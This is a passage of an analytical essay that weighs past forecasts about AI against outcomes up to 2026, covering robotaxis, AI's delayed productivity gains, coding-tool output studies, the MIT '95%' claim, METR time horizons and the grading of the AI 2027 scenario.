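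| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Called correct in July 2026 |
| A service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere, even if only within a limited area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's looks like this, eight years early, but has human help |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date called correct in July 2026, second in "grave danger" |

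In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. His wording helped him, because a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event comes early, not if it comes late or never. He acknowledges this about his forecasts for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong". Even so, the executives had promised early dates, and Brooks directly contradicted them and was right. His record is strong evidence that the industry's dates were too early, but much weaker evidence of how late the cars would be.

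He called the 50-city prediction early because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not grow fivefold in a year. Waymo did better and was in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), but it would still need about 36 more before the end of 2027 to reach 50.

### How much help makes a car driverless?

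Waymo's service in San Francisco complicates Brooks's prediction for 2032. Since 2024 anyone in the city has been able to call a Waymo, ride without a driver and get out more or less where they like. In his January 2025 review, Brooks introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he had said would take much longer but are not what companies had promised. He objects that people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open.

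A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

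Others count the same service as driverless. Waymo (2026) calls its driving fully autonomous and says its remote staff respond to requests from the cars but do not steer them. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, also distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. It allows assistance at level 4, where a car needs no human driver within set limits. Brooks expects more than this from level 4. By SAE's definition, his forecast was eight years too pessimistic, and his forecast for 2021 may have failed too, since Waymo opened its Phoenix service in October 2020. He could fairly reply, though, that the service covered a few suburbs rather than a major city.

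In January 2026 Brooks wrote that remote staff were believed to step in to help self-driving cars every few miles, roughly what The New York Times had reported about Cruise in 2023. Hubbard (2026) has since provided better figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using the state regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles. That is about four stops per hundred rides, so at least 96 in a hundred rides had none. The count may leave out advice given to moving cars, and the rate per mile did not fall from the previous quarter. Still, at that rate the cars are doing nearly all of the driving themselves.

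Brooks also graded himself generously on AI. He had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. Yet he describes these models in his scorecard as the same kind of neural network with many more layers. He was right about the timing, but the advance came from deep learning, the technology he thought the field would have to move beyond.

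### Who lost and who is still driving

Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, in December 2020. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year and a half earlier, and required Uber to invest $400 million in Aurora. When Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

Of the self-driving car companies that failed, Cruise got the furthest. Investors valued it at more than $30 billion in 2021, and it was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 a human driver's car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its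 taxi service in December 2024.

Waymo kept going. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that its rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Growth seems to have slowed since. In November the company still put the figure at "over half a million", and FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, thinks Waymo is very unlikely to meet its target of a million a week by the end of the year. In California, where the regulator publishes monthly figures, Hubbard found a record 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, which was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in the state that quarter.

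Even Waymo, the most successful company in the industry, has fallen well short of what it told the public to expect. In March 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. Eight years later it has 4,488 vehicles and provides roughly a fourteenth as many trips.

Waymo's cars still struggle with unusual situations. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere for the second time that year. Waymo also recalled its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026)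 reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. On ordinary streets the record is much better. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, and Hubbard found that its collision rate in California, which includes even the slightest contact, was the lowest in seven quarters.

Waymo's American rivals are far behind. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, but a month later the plan was to double a fleet of about 30. By August 2026 the cars appeared to be running without these monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's total at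 one million unsupervised miles in September and Waymo's lead at 200 million. Tesla's total was close to two million by the end of that month, according to Su Yang of Tencent (2026). Waymo was driving about six million miles a week by late November, a rate that covers two million miles in less than three days. Amazon's Zoox runs small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Waymo's nearest competitor by volume is the Chinese company Baidu, which reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

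Passengers can now buy much of what the industry promised, in some cities and on some roads, but revenue is still small. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $284 million at the end of 2025. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $126 billion, more than 400 times as much. Alphabet supplied most of the $16 billion raised in that round. Brooks points out that all three companies that have run driverless taxis in America had a large corporation behind them. He thinks that if Waymo and Zoox both failed, it would be many years before anyone else there could raise enough money to try again.

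Self-driving cars thus met the first condition of the winter forecasts, and investors noticed. The shortfall was large and public, and it cost several companies billions of dollars. But funding for AI as a whole soon recovered. Stanford's AI Index shows that private AI investment fell in 2022 and 2023, then rose strongly in 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five weeks after Argo closed. In January 2024, with Cruise's cars off the road, Brooks warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Nearly three years later, that winter has not come. Carmakers and Uber, which had paid for much of the failed work, wanted software that could drive. A car's trouble with left turns gave them good reason to stop, but it gave other investors little reason to doubt a program that could write essays and code.

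## Missing economic gains: few good uses, or a long delay?

Self-driving cars earned little because they were not ready. Other kinds of AI, such as speech recognition and ad placement, already worked well by 2016, yet they had no visible effect on total economic output. In December 2016, Robin Hanson argued that this was because few uses of the new methods would be profitable. The following year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that the gains were coming but would take many years to show. Investors need to know which is right, because a company should keep spending on AI only if its gains are on the way.

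### Hanson's pipes

Hanson began his essay on Overcoming Bias by imagining an invention that improves pipes. If it made pipes of every size cheaper, it could be worth as much as the world now spends on them, and if small pipes do most of the useful work, most of the benefit would come from those. If it improved only the very largest pipes, newspapers would cover the spectacular demonstrations, but the total saving would be far smaller.

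Hanson compared deep learning to an invention for large pipes. It worked best with huge amounts of data and needed scarce, expensive staff, so it suited the biggest prediction problems. He thought most of the value firms got from their data came from simple methods and small datasets. He had passed on a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced AI need only "linear regression on cleaned-up data", and he said almost everyone who had seen such projects from the inside agreed. Linear regression finds the straight line that best fits a set of figures. A shop might use it to predict ice-cream sales from the temperature.

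An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the problems matters. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $50 billion comes from using data to make predictions. A few very large problems, such as choosing which advertisement to show, account for $10 billion, and thousands of small ones for the other $40 billion. A new method raises the value of a prediction by 50%. If it works on every problem, the economy gains $25 billion, or 2.5%. If it works only on the largest, the economy gains $5 billion, or 0.5%. Even a method that raised the value of the largest predictions by 150% would add only $15 billion.

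Hanson also expected waste. Managers who didn't understand the new methods were pressing their staff to use them, and the staff complied, partly to look skilled. If firms in the example push the method onto a quarter of the small problems, where it costs more than it is worth and destroys half their value, they would lose $5 billion, which cancels the whole gain.

These results depend on how much of the value lies in small problems, and Hanson had no figures for that, only the experience of people who had replied to a tweet. The example also keeps the number of prediction problems fixed. A cheap enough method would lead people to use predictions for new problems, and then $50 billion would be the wrong starting figure.

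His essay is more useful for its tests. If AI were about to transform the economy, he argued, firms trying the new methods should be succeeding at an "awe-inspiring rate" and earning huge new revenues across a very wide range of uses, and share prices in the field should have risen much further than they had. He accepted that self-driving cars might be one of the rare large uses, but argued that replacing most drivers over a few decades would be no faster than past automation. To be clearly unusual, AI would have to displace another ten occupations as large as driving in the same period.

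Figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues show how demanding this test is. American companies employed 3.5 million drivers in 2016. If automation cut that to 1.5 million, the private sector could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Output per worker would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. Eleven changes of this size would free 22 million workers, or 18% of the total, far below the 47% of jobs in the forecast that Hanson attacked.

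### The productivity paradox

The three economists started from the same lack of visible gains. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the earlier rate and in 54 at the later one. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other rich countries with data. The slowdown began years before the deep learning boom, so AI can't have caused it. The puzzle was why such impressive technology had done nothing to reverse it.

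The economists considered four explanations. The first was false hopes, meaning that the technology would never do much for the economy as a whole. The second was mismeasurement. Smartphones and social networks cost little or nothing to use, so people may benefit from them in ways that national output does not include. But several studies using different methods had found that mismeasurement could not explain most of the slowdown, and statisticians had surely missed benefits in earlier periods too. The third was that a few firms captured the gains while others wasted effort trying to take them away. Targeted advertising is partly a contest of this kind, because one shop's extra sale is often another's loss. The economists found some support for this explanation but doubted that the waste was large enough to cancel the gains.

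They preferred the fourth explanation, implementation lag, the delay between a technology becoming available and its effects showing in output and income. Firms need time to install enough of the new equipment, and more time to work out how to use it. Electricity is their main historical example. At least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the modern form of alternating current began to spread. Early adopters mostly used electricity to run their existing machinery more cheaply. The larger gains came when managers replaced the factory's central power source with a motor for each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which made assembly lines practical.

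Computers followed a similar course. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms gained little in the first year after investing in information technology, but that the benefits then grew, peaking after about seven years. Online shopping also spread slowly, from 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, when it was already widely discussed, to nearly 10% almost two decades later.

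Brynjolfsson and colleagues also showed that, in American data since 1948, labour productivity growth in one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth over the next. Poor recent figures therefore don't prove that AI will disappoint. The finding doesn't show that AI will succeed either, since a useless technology would leave the same poor figures.

Electricity and computers are weaker evidence for a long delay than they seem, since they are cited only because they eventually produced economic gains. People who waited for nuclear power to become "too cheap to meter" also thought the gains were only delayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that case and a few like it, but their comparison still relies mainly on technologies that succeeded. They also point out that knowledgeable investors were betting on AI, but that doesn't help a reader judge whether those investors are wrong.

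### The J-curve, step by step

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sketched in 2017 why productivity might look worse before it improves. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) develops the idea, starting from the fact that much of what a firm must build to use a new technology never appears in its accounts. The firm may have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and teach its customers new habits. These are investments just as a new machine is, but statisticians mostly miss them.

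Consider a firm with 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. The numbers are again invented.

1. For two years the firm moves ten of the workers from making goods to writing software and redesigning procedures. It now makes $9 million of goods a year instead of $10 million, so its measured output per worker falls by 10%.
2. If the ten workers' results are worth what they cost, the firm is also building $1 million of hidden assets a year. Its true output is still $10 million.
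3. In the third year the ten go back to making goods, and the new procedures bring in an extra $400,000. Measured output per worker jumps from $90,000 to $104,000, almost 16%, although true output has risen by only 4%.

Measured productivity is too low while the firm is building and grows too fast afterwards. For a whole economy, the error in the official growth rate is

error = (income from hidden assets ÷ output) × growth of those assets − (spending on hidden assets ÷ output) × growth of that spending

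Suppose that early on, the spending is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year, while the income from existing hidden assets is 1% of output and the assets grow by 20% a year. The error is (1% × 20%) − (2% × 30%), so official growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. Years later, the spending might be 3% of output and growing by 2%, while the income is 6% of output and the assets grow by 10%. Official growth is then about 0.5 points too high. The error disappears once the spending and the assets have both settled down. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises like a letter J.

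The effect seems to have been large for computers. In the 2021 version of their study, the economists estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level when hidden investment in hardware and software was included. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain.

They found much less for AI. American output fell short by $107 billion in 2017, and companies worldwide had invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. To explain the shortfall, hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times the visible amount. They thought this possible for that one year, because the ratio had once been even higher for computers. But AI investment had been several times smaller only a few years earlier, so AI could not account for most of a slowdown that had begun more than ten years before.

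The method could be seriously misleading in a bubble because the economists can't observe hidden assets directly and have to infer them from share prices. When investors value a company at far more than its buildings and machines, the economists count much of the difference as procedures and skills. This is reasonable if investors are right on average, but if they are overpaying for AI, the method counts the excess as hidden capital and predicts productivity gains that won't come.

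### Do language models make small uses pay?

The productivity slowdown had not ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk given less than three weeks before the release, Syverson (2022) counted more than fifteen years of slow growth, affecting 27 of 32 rich countries.

ChatGPT challenged Hanson's premise. In 2016 a firm that wanted to use deep learning usually had to collect its own data and hire specialists to train a network for each task, so the cost was worthwhile only for large problems. The developer of a general-purpose language model trains it once and spreads the cost over everyone who uses it. An office worker can then ask it to summarise a contract or reword a difficult email. In Hanson's terms, this improves small pipes, which he had not expected. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that the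 boom looked much like earlier ones and that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones.

People do seem to find small uses of AI worthwhile. According to the Law Gazette, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study known for its 95% figure quoted a company lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the specialised contract tool her employer had installed for $50,000. Fortune (2025) reports that, in the same study, workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions.

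Hanson has held up better on the tasks he was writing about. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that most systems for predicting what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, still relied on regression and other decades-old techniques. Language models have opened up a great deal of work with text and code, but they have changed much less in the prediction problems for which Hanson thought simple statistics were enough.

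The number of worthwhile uses has grown, but the gain also depends on how often people use the tools. According to Todd, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If all tasks took equally long and AI halved the time for each task it was used on, workers would save just under 3% of their hours. The United Nations University cites research in which workers reported a similar saving, averaging 2.8% of their hours, or about 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. Workers received only 3% to 7% of the gains as higher pay.

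Workers may, however, overestimate how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, described by Quartz (2026), software developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR later saw some evidence that newer tools did speed people up, but did not consider it reliable. The trial studied experienced programmers, so it doesn't show that office workers misjudge by as much, but it is a good reason to prefer studies that measure output.

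By 2026, Hanson's tests gave mixed results. The revenue of the leading AI developers had grown enormously but was still about a thousandth of world output. Share prices in the field were at record highs, as he had said they should be, but they would also be high in a bubble. The labour market showed no change of the kind he described, and nothing close to eleven jobs the size of driving had disappeared. In the spring of 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan cited his finding with approval in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

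### From code to software

Programming is the best place to look for larger gains, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that AI was generating more than a quarter of new code at Google by October 2024. It also cites a study of 170,000 developers, which estimated that by the end of that year, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions published by American contributors. Developers who adopted AI contributed only 3.6% more code per quarter, so heavy use had apparently replaced typing more than it had increased the amount of code.

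The most detailed evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). The economists followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They compared each new AI user with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous twelve weeks. Comparing users with apparent non-users in the same week would have been misleading, because many of the apparent non-users were already using AI privately.

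The study covered three generations of tools. The earliest suggested code as the developer typed, the next wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the latest could work on an assignment alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
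| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers with every AI tool wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

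A small calculation shows how tight a limit this is. If code C and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally, that elasticity gives an output of

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights produce a ceiling.

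This result fits neither explanation neatly. Software developers have a good use for AI, contrary to what Hanson would have expected, but waiting alone will not raise the ceiling. It will rise only if AI becomes good enough to need less review, or if companies change how they review and release software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would call the second change a complementary investment.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. New apps became more common on three of the four marketplaces they examined, with sharp increases in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of them did not attract even a modest number of users. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover the good ones, but the data don't show which.

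The study has important limitations. It mostly covers public projects, so it misses the software that companies write for their own use, a large part of the industry. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, making it look more effective than it is, though similar tests on coding tools without AI reduce this concern somewhat. The tools that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the code they wrote had not yet shipped.

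### The 95% figure

Company accounts seem much bleaker. The headline finding of the MIT study, by the Media Lab's Project NANDA, was that 95% of organisations were getting nothing back from the $30 billion to $40 billion that businesses had spent on generative AI. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the study as saying that "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", while most had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact".

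That claim is narrower than the headline. A pilot that saves a company $200,000 a year is a success for most purposes, but it isn't extracting millions and may not show up in the accounts. The wording also switches between organisations and pilots. If a company runs ten pilots and one succeeds, 90% of its pilots have failed, but the company has still earned a return.

The evidence behind the figure was thin. According to PPC Land, the researchers reviewed over 300 AI projects that companies had made public, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Managers who attend conferences and companies that publicise their projects are not random samples. Five per cent of 52 organisations is about three. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

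The study also measured formal projects, although it reports that much of the use was informal. When an employee finishes early by using a private chatbot account, the benefit may go into better work or a shorter day, and company accounts won't attribute it to AI. Most companies had also been using generative AI for two years or less, and if it follows the pattern of earlier information technology, returns should still be small at that stage. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the technology has failed, and better evidence that installing AI does not produce quick profits. The machine-written summary *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* also suggests this. It describes a study in which 90% of firms reported no significant effect of AI on their productivity over three years.

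Hanson could claim some of this as support, since he expected fashion to push firms into poor projects. But the researchers blamed much of the trouble on systems that did not retain feedback or adapt to how a company works. Hanson had also listed the need for "larger reorganizations" among the obstacles to using predictions well. He therefore agrees with Brynjolfsson and colleagues about the obstacles but disagrees about how many firms will find them worth removing.

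### How long is a long delay?

The case for delay has recently gained support from people who are often sceptical of AI companies' claims. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients won't get new drugs much sooner while clinical trials still take years. The useful question is therefore whether regulators and researchers can make testing faster without making it less safe.

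On this view, the gains are late for reasons that better models alone won't remove, and they won't arrive automatically. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI systems write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Much office work is similarly open-ended, so some of the delay that seems to come from slow organisations may come from the technology's limits.

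Rodney Brooks, whose predictions about the timing of self-driving cars held up better than the industry's, expects a much longer wait. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) distinguishes how long it takes to do research, build hype (which is much quicker), spread a finished product, and reshape an economy. He thinks people confuse these time scales, for instance by assuming that a field producing new results every six months will change the economy as fast. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, he writes, even though copying it costs nothing. Programmers began developing Linux, a free operating system, in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Technologies that reshaped the economy, such as household electricity and container shipping, needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so.

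When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone had made the mistake of thinking so about every earlier technology. That dismisses the question too quickly, because AI coding tools have spread much faster than Linux did. Within two and a half years of the first widely used AI coding assistant, AI was writing nearly a third of the Python functions in the study of American programmers. But the small rise in releases fits Brooks's view that economic effects take far longer than adoption.

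The length of the delay matters to investors even if the gains are certain. To an investor who wants a return of 8% a year, $100 expected in five years is worth $68 today, and $100 expected in 25 years is worth $15. Even if Brynjolfsson and Brooks are both right that AI will transform the economy, an investor who paid a price based on Brynjolfsson's seven years would do badly if the gains took Brooks's fifty.

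### When a delay turns out to be a failure

Supporters of the delay theory can explain any disappointing year by asking for more time, so the theory needs a starting date to be testable. They could choose 2012, when deep learning took off, or 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they could move the date with each new generation of AI. Once the date is fixed, the theory makes several predictions that would prove wrong if AI had few good uses.

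The benefits should grow with experience. If language models follow the seven-year pattern of earlier information technology, firms that began using them seriously in 2023 should see their largest gains around 2030, and should be more productive than late starters well before that. If early adopters are no more productive by 2028 than similar firms that waited, that will be strong evidence against the delay theory. The seven-year figure comes from computers and may not be exact for AI, but the gains should at least be rising.

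If the gains are only delayed, firms should also be paying for the changes expected to produce them. Companies that installed large planning systems almost always spent several times as much on training and redesign as on the hardware and software. A firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions and leaves its procedures alone isn't building hidden assets, so its poor results today are no reason to expect good ones later. Researchers can check this by asking firms what they spend on such changes, instead of relying on share prices.

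In software, the gap between code written and software released should narrow. By the end of 2027, developers will have had tools that work on their own for more than two years, long enough for most of their code to reach users. If they are writing even more code by then, but releases are still only 30% higher and new apps still don't attract a larger audience, slow shipping will no longer be a plausible explanation.

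The broadest test is national productivity. Brynjolfsson has forecast that productivity in American private business outside farming will grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to Best Practice AI's *Why is the AI productivity paradox happening*. A ten-year average is sensible because single years are erratic. Labour productivity grew by 3.6% in 2009, during a deep recession, and not at all in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But 1.8% is not a high bar for a transformative technology, since the average from 1947 to 2018 was 2.1%. Growth could exceed 1.8% with little help from AI, or fall short despite AI's help if something else held the economy back. To attribute the result to AI, economists would also have to show that productivity grew fastest in the industries that used it most.

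## The argument that expectations have been too low

Brynjolfsson and Brooks both explain why AI's gains might be slow to arrive. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it is a mistake to say that AI has fallen short of expectations. In October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If he is right, AI has gone from trailing expectations in 2018 to exceeding them, and people who relied on a typical forecast have no reason to be disappointed.

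### Todd's scoring

Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to record what people expect of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Wave 2* (2025) covered science and medicine and had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

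Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He expected faster progress than most other members on both benchmarks below, so their forecasts were even further off than his. The table shows the main forecasts he checked.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
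| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

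According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were the only group that mostly erred towards optimism. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, but he greatly underestimated progress in the other two. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on national output or employment yet.

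Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what low scores meant. Suppose the best system scores 2% on a test and 4% four months later. Someone who adds two points every four months will expect 8% a year after the first result, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 16%.

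The date of the scoring favours Todd's conclusion a little, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd suspects that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers' annualised revenue will turn out too high. The timing affects the overall count more than it affects the biggest misses, since a score of 94% will still stand at the end of the year. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results may also reflect a single surprise about one kind of work, because both benchmarks use problems whose answers a computer can check.

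### How METR measures time horizons

The task lengths in the table are time horizons, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. METR's staff collect tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours'. They pay skilled people to do the tasks and record how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

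p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

For a hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and k = 0.86, the formula gives an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 40-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only two hours. A headline about AI that can do "ten-hour tasks" may therefore describe a system that is too unreliable for a task that takes an afternoon. The ten hours also refers to how long a person would need, and the AI may finish in minutes.

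Time horizons are useful to forecasters because they have no maximum score. METR can always add longer tasks. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which gave people a trend to extrapolate.

However, METR's estimates for the best systems are very uncertain because it has few tasks that would take a person several days, and its tasks are tidier than most jobs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds that nobody knows what horizon a system would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Reaching a three-hour horizon eight months early is good evidence of faster progress on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about how soon AI could do a programmer's whole job.

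### Open problems in mathematics

The largest error in Todd's table concerns research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these problems in 2000. In September 2026, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

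The researchers may have thought an earlier date possible despite their median of 2054. Someone can give an event an even chance of happening within thirty years and a few per cent chance of happening within two. But probably few of them gave much weight to 2026, even though they were specialists in the technology. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance, which he did in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

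Todd explains his own 7% partly by saying he thought AI might do very well on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and still lack the original insight needed to solve an open problem. The distinction seemed sensible at the time, and Marcus and Chollet had made similar ones in 2017 and 2018. In mathematics, however, the difference was much smaller than Todd supposed.

These results also answer the common objection that an AI system may have seen test questions, or very similar ones, in its training. No one had solved these problems before, so their solutions could not have been in the training data. Mathematics is still an unusual field, because a proof is either valid or not and a system can try thousands of approaches without harming anyone. Work such as surgery or sales management lacks these advantages.

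### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people did expect too much. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes companies automating first programming and then AI research, which leads to machines far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared each measurable prediction with what happened and expressed the result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

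The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that overall AI progress in 2025 was about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up the developers' own research less than predicted, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

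In August 2026 the group revised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, with about 0.75 as its working figure. Part of the increase may come from a change in the questions, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. At a pace of 0.75, events that the scenario places a year after its starting point would happen after 16 months. The group calculates that, at this pace, AI would be able to take over programming at a leading AI company in mid-2027.

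A scenario in which AI transforms the world within three years was therefore too fast by about a quarter. That is a much smaller error than the researchers' 28 years, although the scenario's most extreme events are still to come, and its authors could still be badly wrong about those. They wrote it as the single most likely course of events, not as their central forecast, and they thought there was a lot of probability that progress would be slower. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030.

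Company leaders did worse with their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. It marks one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four it marks as wrong came from company leaders:

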